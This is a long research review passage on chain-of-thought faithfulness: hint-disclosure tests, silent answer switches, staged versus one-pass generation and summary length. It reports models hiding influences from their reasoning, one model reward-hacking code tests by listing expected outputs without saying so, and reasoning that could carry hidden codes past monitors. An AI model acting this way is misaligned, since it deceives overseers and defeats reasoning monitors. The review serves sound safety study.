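For the black-square hint, the prompt's worked examples marked each correct answer with a square, and the final question had a square beside an option that could be wrong. In another test, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" When models then changed their answers, almost none attributed the change to this objection in their reasoning.

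DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base as R1, mentioned the professor's opinion in only 7% of the cases where it switched its answer. Reasoning models write two to five times as much, so they might mention the hint more often because they mention more of everything. To account for this, Chua and Evans also counted cases where the reasoning said the hint had an influence when it did not, and the reasoning models still did better overall. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not help significantly, so adding such a line to a one-pass prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

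Training may be part of the explanation. Developers have often trained ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole output, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward model, and it preferred reasoning that didn't mention the hint to reasoning that did in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

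Other experiments have produced different rates. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tried six types of hint and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) with similar hints and found a rate of 74.8% for R1. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of disclosure. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used and how disclosure was judged.

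In Young's data, the measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on the judging method. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and passed the rest to three other models. It counted 8,485, or 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, Claude's rate was 53.9% and the second method's was 97.3%. The keyword step could accept reasoning that only mentioned the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so we don't know which count is more accurate.

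By Claude's count, disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. Rates also varied by type of hint. In their reasoning, models disclosed only 35.5% of the hints stating that they had given the same answer before, but 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. These figures are for the thinking traces. Models mention hints much less often in the responses that users see, as a later section discusses.

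### How the delivery of a cue changes disclosure

All these hints were part of the prompt. A model working as an agent also receives information from tools, for example when it searches a user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested whether a hint's source affects what a model discloses in its reasoning.

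Each of the 5,000 main test cases contained a request for a view on some matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, with identical text in both locations. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference.

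Disclosure counted only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. All 15 open-weight models disclosed this less often when the evidence came from a tool, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop for tool evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every condition, 43% to 58% of answers across all the models matched the user's preference, so the low disclosure rates did not come from a shortage of matching answers.

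Gema and colleagues also calculated the rate of silent switches, much as in the table for models A and B. They multiplied the share of answers that followed the preference by the share of those answers that did not disclose it. Every model had more silent switches when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them, though sometimes only because silent switches became more common with user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

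An answer can match a preference by coincidence, so to reduce such matches the researchers counted only cases where the model had not taken a firm position when answering without the evidence. A second judge model gave different absolute rates but reproduced the main differences. A developer who tests disclosure only with hints in the user's message is therefore likely to overestimate disclosure in a system that reads documents or emails.

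### What the tests measure

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affects an answer, so an omission may make the reasoning incomplete without making it wrong.

The researchers gave three small models three kinds of hints. In at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched, the reasoning failed the hint test. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

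They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let h(c, s) be the probability of the hinted answer given context c and reasoning s. Let c′ be the context with the hint added, and s′ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Then:

direct effect = h(c′, s) − h(c, s)

indirect effect = h(c, s′) − h(c, s)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when the context contains no hint and the reasoning was written without one. Adding the hint to the context but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving the hint out but using reasoning written with the hint present gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. The model doesn't see the hint in the second case, so the increase must come from the reasoning.

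Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When the hint was a tag in the prompt that stated the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

This is good evidence that reasoning can matter while omitting a hint, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn from the reasoning why the model chose that answer. The false claim about the Hohokam may well have led the model to its answer, but a reader still wouldn't learn of the professor's role. In the terms used here, such a response is traceable to reasoning that is not fully faithful.

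Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They sampled many outputs per question and measured how often at least one disclosed the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, the figure for one model reached nearly 90%, which they take as a sign that the single outputs were merely incomplete. But if each output had only a 10% chance of disclosing the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, and users normally see only one output. They acknowledge that their measure might pick out favourable samples, but point out that extra samples hardly raised the figure for the other two hints, which they would not expect if disclosure were random.

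Their judge was also poor at recognising disclosure of the hint. Only 36% of the cases it marked as disclosure were correct, and it found only 31% of the actual disclosures. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests that altered the reasoning or the model, using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three requirements that a single score can fail to distinguish. Reasoning is sufficient if someone who saw only the reasoning could predict the response with little uncertainty. It is complete if, once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the response, or I(c; r | s) ≈ 0. It is necessary if changing it changes the response. Reasoning that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, while truncating the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it tests whether it is necessary.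 Reasoning can meet any one of these requirements and fail another.

Jia and colleagues tried several automatic measures on two models whose rates of hint disclosure they already knew, 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. One measure of necessity, which compared the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning, ranked the models in the opposite order to their disclosure rates. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased. But Qwen3-8B may have needed its reasoning less even though it disclosed hints more often, since the requirements are independent. Jia and colleagues also judged the measures against hint disclosure, a test that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

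Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and usefulness for oversight need separate evidence. In their study of security flaws, they altered a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. The stated reasoning step therefore seemed to have some connection to the computation behind the answer. But the jury of models described earlier could not grade the analyses reliably. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

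In the other case, a hint cited an authority, and a monitoring model correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Both cases are small, but they show why a developer who wants to use reasoning for oversight should test it directly, by comparing how many problems reviewers catch with and without the reasoning.

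### Which steps people think mattered

People may misunderstand readable reasoning even when every sentence makes sense, and this is the strongest reason to distrust it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 university graduates on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about simple arithmetic problems.

The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed one. Participants saw the original reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. They also saw how the later sentence would begin if the correct choice were removed from the reasoning.

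Participants were right 29% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. No participant reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a detectable difference. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants scored 37.8% on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on reasoning by Qwen3-32B.

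In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began planning what to calculate instead. A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

This example also shows the study's limits. It measured what made the model write a particular sentence next, which can depend on wording that has little to do with the arithmetic. It did not measure whether removing a sentence changed the final answer, or whether participants could tell if the calculation supported that answer. People may be able to check an argument quite well even if they can't tell how the model used it.

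### When a task needs the reasoning

Incomplete reasoning can still be informative, particularly when the model can't do the task without writing its reasoning out, as in the cipher experiments. The text then has to contain at least some of the work that produces the answer.

Oversight may also not require a complete explanation. A reviewer who sees a plan to do something harmful can intervene without knowing everything else that influenced the model. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the example of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. However, reasoning that contains nothing alarming is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since the hint tests show that models often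 leave influences out of their reasoning.

How much a task depends on written reasoning varies by model. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI itself described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". A developer therefore can't assume that a result from 2023, or even from the previous model, still holds.

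Developers can run the basic checks on their own task by measuring the model's accuracy without reasoning, then inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether the responses change. For the careers chatbot, they could take a sample of outputs, change how the reasoning describes the applicant's mood, have the model regenerate the replies and count how many still offer as much reassurance.

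## Whether separate stages make the reasoning more faithful

In staged generation, the contents of the second call mostly determine whether the response has to depend on the reasoning. Leaving out the user's message makes the reply easier to explain but can lose information.

Suppose the careers chatbot's first call describes the applicant as anxious, and a developer replaces this with "calm and well prepared" to see whether the reply changes. The table shows invented results for the two designs.

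| The second call contains | Reassuring opening before the edit | Reassuring opening after the edit | Replies that address the CV gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and reasoning | 90% | 70% | 98% |
| Reasoning only | 90% | 5% | 40% |

The edit lowers the share of reassuring replies by only 20 percentage points when the second call includes the message, compared with 85 points when it doesn't, because the message still tells the model that the applicant can't sleep. Leaving the message out makes the reply much easier to trace to the reasoning, but the reply then addresses the CV gap only if the first call mentioned it.

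A two-call system that passes on the whole message, as *Cue-CoT*'s did, leaves the same shortcut open as one-pass generation.

If the stage that writes the response doesn't see the prompt, the reasoning is automatically complete in the sense used by Jia and colleagues, because the prompt can't add anything to it. The reasoning may still be unnecessary, since a model that opened every reply with the same reassurance, whatever the reasoning said, would meet the completeness requirement while ignoring its reasoning.

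### Answering sub-questions in separate calls

The most direct comparison is *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It tested three ways of reasoning on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, using a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In one method, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought in a single output. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", it also wrote a single output, but divided the reasoning into sub-questions and answered them. The sub-questions were when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004).

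In "factored decomposition", the model received the original question in one call and wrote a list of sub-questions. It answered each sub-question in a fresh call that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. The model then received the answers, updated its list and continued until it had enough information. A final call contained the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

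The table gives averages over the four sets. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one output | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

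The middle column separates the effect of the format from the effect of the separate calls. Most of the increase for inserted mistakes came from writing the reasoning as sub-questions, which a one-pass prompt can also request. Nearly all of the increase for truncation came from the separate calls. The sub-question format made the model more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion, while separate calls made it much less vulnerable.

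The last result makes sense because the user's suggestion was part of the original question, so the calls that answered the sub-questions never contained it. The suggestion could still influence which sub-questions the model wrote and how it used the answers at the end, which may account for the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Another bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

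Separate calls reduced the number of answers that a hidden influence changed, but there is no sign that they made the model more likely to report the influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion in the reasoning they checked, whichever method it used. Users still benefit from the reduced influence, but a reviewer who reads the reasoning to find such influences gains little.

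Separate calls also lowered accuracy by about four points. On elementary science questions, the method scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model scored with worked examples and no reasoning. Sometimes the model generated a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer and then repeated it. Because the final answer is more sensitive to inserted mistakes, a real mistake that nobody notices is also more likely to affect it.

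The comparison tested one model, now several generations old, on multiple-choice questions. It also provides little evidence about the effect of hiding the context from the response, because the final call always contained the original question.

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, asked whether the steps in a single output use only the information they appear to use. Their prompts laid out each step like a call to a Python function, with a name, inputs and an output, though the model wrote the whole trace itself. One task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and one of its steps compared the sport an athlete plays with the sport an action belongs to.

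The researchers removed the athlete's sport from the comparison step's inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible. Accuracy stayed at about 98% because the model could still read the missing information earlier in its output. When they ran the step in a separate call with only its stated input, its result matched the original in 56.8% of cases. The final answers were still almost as accurate, because the model often added another comparison step and got that one right.

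Someone reading the one-pass trace would have been misled about what the comparison was based on. However, this step was deliberately broken. Among 25 ordinary steps from language tasks, Cohen and Cohen found only three where isolation significantly changed the rest of the trace, and one of those had another possible explanation. Isolation also reduced accuracy on 16 steps that a program could check, from 97.5% within the full trace to 91.0% in separate calls.

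### Hiding the question from the response

Other researchers have removed the question from the step that produces the answer. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) alternated two kinds of call to a DeepMind model with seven billion parameters. The selection call received the question and a list of facts, and picked the facts needed for one step. The inference call received only those facts and wrote a new one that followed from them. The software added the new fact to the list and repeated the process a fixed number of times, and the last inference was the answer.

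For example, in one problem the model had to give the colour of Greg, a lion. The model selected the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. It then selected this rule and the fact that Greg is a lion, and inferred that Greg is white. The input to the inference call did not include the question, so the model could not skip the selected facts and answer directly.

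When the model wrote freely in the selection call, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score each fact on the list and took the one with the highest probability. A follow-up paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), kept the rule that the selection may contain only statements from the context.

Across ten logic tasks, the method answered 58.75% of questions correctly, compared with 41.32% for the same model with a chain of thought and 2.94% with direct answers. The last figure is misleadingly low because it counts only answers that match the expected wording exactly. When the model ranked the possible answers instead, direct answering scored 57.31%.

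Separate stages improved accuracy here, whereas they lowered it in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The tasks suited the method, since the context contained every fact the model needed. The design also differed from the chain of thought in several ways, including the ban on invented facts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the question. Creswell and colleagues inferred from the design that the answer depended on the selected facts, but did not test this by, for example, inserting mistakes.

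Many tasks don't come with a complete list of facts. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found that hiding the question from the model that chooses the answer worked badly for questions that need common sense. They trained versions of T5, a model with 220 million parameters, on questions with explanations written by people. One model wrote an explanation from the question, and a separate model chose the answer using only that explanation and the answer options.

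One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense next to the question, but a model given only the explanation and the options has to guess the question.

The table shows the answering model's percentage accuracy with different inputs. CoS-E contains commonsense questions and has two versions. In E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

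| Data set | Human explanation and question | Human explanation only | Pipeline's explanation only | Joint model's explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 98.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 6 to 12 points on the commonsense questions, even when people had written the explanations. It lowered them by only one point on E-SNLI, probably because the people who wrote those explanations were told to make them self-contained. A developer who hides the message from the second call should therefore instruct the model in the first call to include everything the response needs.

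The larger losses came from poor explanations. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 53.5% when the pipeline's first model wrote the explanations. A joint model, which produced the answer and the explanation in one output, wrote explanations that pointed to the correct answer more often. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation depends on the answer it explains, so the first model in a pipeline must implicitly predict the answer, although it was not trained on any answers.

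They also tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations were connected. As they added increasing noise to the input, the quality of both outputs stayed stable at first, then fell sharply at about the same noise level. When they hid the words that mattered most for the answer and retrained the model, the explanations got worse than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise hurt the answers more than hiding random words.

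Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these two tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could pass both if the question produced the answer and the explanation separately, as in the common-cause arrangement described earlier. The joint model also wrote its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that one-pass reasoning is faithful when it comes before the answer, but it does show that a pipeline that appears to guarantee faithfulness can produce much worse explanations.

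Larger models can lose less when the question is hidden, particularly if they have been trained to work that way. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One had to answer from its reasoning alone, while the other was also given the question. The training was otherwise the same, which makes this the cleanest test of how showing the question to the answering step affects the results.

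The table gives the accuracy of both versions in per cent. The last column shows how many more points of accuracy the reasoning-only version lost when the researchers corrupted its reasoning, for example by deleting words or replacing characters.

| Question set | Reasoning only | Question and reasoning | Extra loss from corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 57.1 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
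| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 11.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 25.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.5 | 68.7 | 4.4 |
| Addition of 15 numbers | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.5 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU and not at all on school science or addition. The reasoning-only version usually depended more on its reasoning, as expected, since it could not see the question. Addition was the exception because neither version could reliably add 15 numbers without writing out the sums, so both needed their reasoning.

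The loss will probably be larger than these figures suggest for a developer who only writes prompts, because this model was trained to include the necessary information in its reasoning.

### What each stage still hides

Splitting the work moves the hidden decision into the first call. Even if the response depends entirely on the reasoning, nobody can see how the first call arrived at it. The careers chatbot might describe an applicant as anxious because of their spelling but give their lack of sleep as the reason. If the second call receives only the word "anxious", we know why the reply is reassuring, but we are still wrong about why the chatbot described the applicant that way.

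*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) described this problem in systems where one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predicting component received nothing else.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selecting component could treat the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, but pass on only "disappointed" because that word should lead the other component to the same prediction. A reader would see a sensible reason for the prediction and not the objectionable one. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

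The selection could also carry information in a form that readers would miss, such as by selecting commas for one verdict and full stops for another. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict such systems' verdicts from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. They point out that this doesn't prove the predicting components used the positions.

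Hidden codes are less of a concern when a developer prompts an existing model twice, since nobody has trained the two calls to work together. Viteri and colleagues did train the two stages together, and they checked for a code by giving the reasoning to other models. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers as the reasoning improved during training, so the useful content was probably in ordinary language.

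This check can't detect a dominant selector, however, because a stage that settles on an answer and then picks reasoning to fit it doesn't need a code. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their model could do this while reading the question, and they don't claim full faithfulness. Selection-Inference has the same weakness, because its selection call sees the question and could choose facts that lead to an answer it has already settled on.

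Separate stages give a reviewer smaller pieces to examine. For example, anyone can look up when The Shins formed without knowing how the model produced the date. A later section covers using separate calls to check such facts. But these checks only test whether a step is correct, and a correct step can still hide the reason the model chose it. To look for hidden reasons, a developer can run the hint test on the first call alone. For the careers chatbot, the developer would add spelling mistakes to some messages and check whether the description of the applicant changes without mentioning the mistakes.

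### Evidence from newer models

All the comparisons above date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues with models from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers still rely on the older work. Young cites that experiment as evidence that decomposition improves faithfulness, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) lists separately answered sub-questions among the existing ways to improve it.

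The closest recent test, in *OrchestraBench* (2026), measured how many of the expected intermediate results appeared in a model's output, not whether its answers depended on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved short arithmetic problems that have three natural steps, either by breaking them up or in a single step. It got every answer right both ways. Its output contained all the expected intermediate results when it broke the problems up, compared with 37% of them when it did not. The longer output gives a reviewer more to check, but the model may not have needed the intermediate results to solve problems this easy.

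Newer research has also tried to make responses depend on the reasoning without separate calls. Jia and colleagues changed how reinforcement learning updates a model, so that training no longer strengthens the direct path from the prompt to the answer. The model still writes its reasoning and answer in one output, with access to the whole prompt.

In one experiment, a model with four billion parameters had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. It learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never mentioned the cheating. Three of the four modified methods made the reasoning mention it much more often, though they did not stop it.

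Researchers also tested the most stable of these methods on a seven-billion-parameter model, which they trained on mathematics problems without hints. When they later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as one with ordinary training did. But its reasoning showed the hint's influence, at least implicitly, in around 90% of those cases, while ordinary training made such signs rarer over time. The two models were equally accurate on problems without hints. These methods require control over a model's training, so a developer with access only to a finished model has to rely instead on choosing what each call contains.

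## How one-pass output affects length and detail

Wang and colleagues' experiment couldn't fairly test their claim that one-pass output is shorter and less detailed. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test, measuring the length of summaries that models wrote in one pass and in separate stages.

### Drafting and revising a summary

The test used 100 BBC news articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words, each with a requirement for its summary, such as including particular information, using a bulleted list or giving a broad overview. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral 8×7B each drafted a summary, criticised the draft and revised it. The one-pass version listed all three tasks in a single stepwise prompt, while the staged version used a separate call for each task and passed along the earlier output. The draft and critique are the intermediate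 reasoning here, and the revised summary is the response.

The table shows average lengths. The paper gives no unit, but they are probably words.

| Model | Draft, one pass | Draft, separate call | Final summary, one pass | Final summary, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 113.0 | 145.9 | 174.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 97.2 |
| Mixtral | 111.2 | 119.6 | 124.4 | 127.3 |

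Every model's final summaries were shorter in one pass than in three calls, by about 16% for GPT-4, 12% for GPT-3.5 and 2% for Mixtral. But GPT-4's draft was 11% longer in one pass. Its final summary was shorter because revision added only about 20 words, compared with 61 in three calls. The other two models wrote shorter drafts in one pass, and Mixtral then made up most of the difference in revision. A single effect that shortens every part of the output would not produce all three patterns.

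GPT-4 judged the quality of each summary by comparing it with one it had written in a single step, with the pairs in random order. GPT-4's three-call summaries won 77 of 100 comparisons and lost 9, while its one-pass summaries won 53 and lost 18. Three calls also won more comparisons than one pass for GPT-3.5 (21 against 12) and Mixtral (27 against 19).

The judge also assessed missing and irrelevant information separately. GPT-4's three-call summaries left out less information, winning 57 comparisons and losing 5, while its one-pass summaries won 42 and lost 9. On irrelevant information, the three-call summaries won 19 and lost 42, while the one-pass summaries won 12 and lost 31. The longer summaries therefore contained more of the required information, but both designs added material that was not required.

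Sun and colleagues also compared the two designs directly, which Wang and colleagues did not. Two versions of GPT-4, used as judges, rated the three-call summaries better overall and more complete, with little difference in irrelevant information. Two postgraduate students then compared summaries of 30 articles. For GPT-4's summaries, they preferred three calls 14 times and one pass 8 times, with 8 ties. The split was 16 to 9 for GPT-3.5 and 11 to 3 for Mixtral. All three models' results favour three calls, but the samples are small. If the two designs were equally good, three calls would still win at least 14 of the 22 decided comparisons of GPT-4's summaries about one time in seven.

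### Simulated refinement

Sun and colleagues suspect that, when revising in one pass, the model writes some of the flaws into its draft in order to correct them later, which they call simulated refinement. Suppose an article reports that a court fined a company £2 million. The model omits the fine from its draft, notes the omission in its critique, and adds the fine in its revision. The revision looks like a useful correction, but the model might have included the fine immediately if the prompt had asked only for a summary.

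This idea came from two results. GPT-3.5's revised one-pass summaries won 12 comparisons, the same number as its unrevised drafts from a separate call. Mixtral's revised one-pass summaries won 19, and its unrevised drafts won 18. In these cases, revising in one pass produced summaries only about as good as an ordinary first draft.

The other result concerns GPT-3.5's critiques, which Sun and colleagues scored for precision (whether their points are factually correct) and recall (how comprehensive they are). The F1 score combines the two.

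| GPT-3.5's critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.5 |
| Three calls | 40.2 | 25.6 | 24.8 |

The one-pass critiques scored twice as high but led to worse summaries. This could be because the model planted the flaws itself, which would make them easy to identify.

However, the critiques were of different drafts. A weak draft contains real and obvious flaws, whether or not the model planned them. A better draft has fewer flaws, so a model that must criticise it may invent some, which lowers precision. GPT-3.5's one-pass drafts were shorter and won slightly fewer comparisons than its separate drafts, so they may have been easier to criticise.

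GPT-4's results also count against the hypothesis that a model deliberately writes worse drafts when it works in one pass. Its one-pass drafts won 34 comparisons and lost 26 against summaries it had written in a separate call. Nobody scored GPT-4's critiques, because the scoring tool used GPT-4's own output as its reference.

A fairer test would give both sets of drafts to the same separate critique call and count the real flaws in each set. A visible correction is weak evidence that a response has improved. Developers can check for improvement by comparing the revised response with one from a prompt that doesn't ask for a draft or critique.

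### When parts go missing or get worse

A one-pass output can also lack a whole part. Lazarev (2025), in *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, had a model write a digest of a month's research papers on education. The staged version grouped the papers into five themes, summarised each theme, then assembled the summaries and added a short conclusion. A single prompt for all these tasks failed in three of six runs. Twice it returned the five summaries without the final synthesis, and once it wrote about education only in a very broad sense.

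The staged version succeeded, but Lazarev ran it only once, so we don't know how often it fails. The instructions also differed, in that the staged version kept the five summaries in the final text while the single prompt ruled out a theme-by-theme breakdown. When the single prompt worked, its digest overlapped with an expert's almost as much as the staged one did (0.486 against 0.507 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1).

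One-pass output can reduce quality even where length hardly matters. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions, estimated their confidence and decided whether to risk an answer. In the main high-risk setting, a correct answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. If declining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%. Stepwise prompts, which cover all three tasks in one pass, generally scored lower than separate calls. On average across the models, separate calls led to more accurate answers and more frequent use of expected-value reasoning. They also improved the confidence estimates, except on a set of medical questions.

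### Why the response may get shorter

One possible cause is the maximum number of output tokens per call, which the reasoning and the response share in one-pass generation. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and the reasoning takes 3,000, at most 1,000 remain for the response. This can shorten long responses, but it can't explain shorter summaries of about 150 words.

Models can also learn a typical output length from training. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. All stopped at around 2,000 words, though no output reached its token limit. The researchers then trained one base model on three sets of example conversations, filtered to exclude responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

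If a model tends to keep its whole output to a usual length, reasoning would leave less of that length for the response. Bai and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained one model to write long texts directly and another to write a plan first in the same output. After they removed the plan, the second model's texts scored 80.9 out of 100 for matching the requested length, compared with 78.6 for the first. Quality was slightly lower, at 81.8 against 82.3. But every prompt specified a word count, so the result may not apply when a prompt leaves the length open.

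When a model handles several tasks in one output, it can write less for each. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 either one question at a time or 15 in one prompt. With 15 questions, the models' reasoning fell from 2,950 to 710 tokens per question and their answers from 851 to 127. The 851 figure is inflated by one science benchmark, which drew very long answers when its questions were asked one at a time. Without that benchmark, o1's answers still fell from an average of about 392 tokens to 155.

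Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2% when models answered several questions in one output, partly because a model working on a single question sometimes used up its token budget without answering. Srivastava and colleagues conjecture that the models write less to fit everything into one output, or copy the brevity of their first answers. Their result applies only indirectly here, because the tasks were separate questions rather than reasoning and a response based on it.

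A third possibility is that the model shortens early parts to make room for later ones. It would need an internal estimate of length to do this, and the classifiers that Dong and colleagues trained suggest that models have one. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an estimate affects what a model writes. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that predicted the output's length. Shifting the activations along it while the model solved mathematical word problems made the outputs longer or shorter, depending on which way they were shifted.

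The estimate can also change as the model writes. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, but it barely changed at comparable positions without the word. Merzouk and colleagues had only 55 such cases, and they note that the prediction may reflect the word itself rather than the work ahead.

Neither experiment compared one-pass and staged generation. The shorter one-pass drafts by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are consistent with models shortening early parts, while GPT-4's longer draft isn't. Of the three causes, learned habits have the best evidence, though nobody has shown that they explain the differences between the summaries.

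### Writing long texts in sections

Separate calls offer a clearer advantage for texts much longer than a model's usual output. Bai and colleagues built AgentWrite, in which GPT-4o planned each section and its word count. Software then called the model once per section, giving it the plan and all the text so far. This raised GPT-4o's maximum output from about 2,000 words to 20,000.

The table shows results for requests of 4,000 words or more, with both scores out of 100. GPT-4o also judged the quality.

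| Method | Matches requested length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in one output | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| One section after another | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| All sections at the same time | 87.3 | 80.9 |

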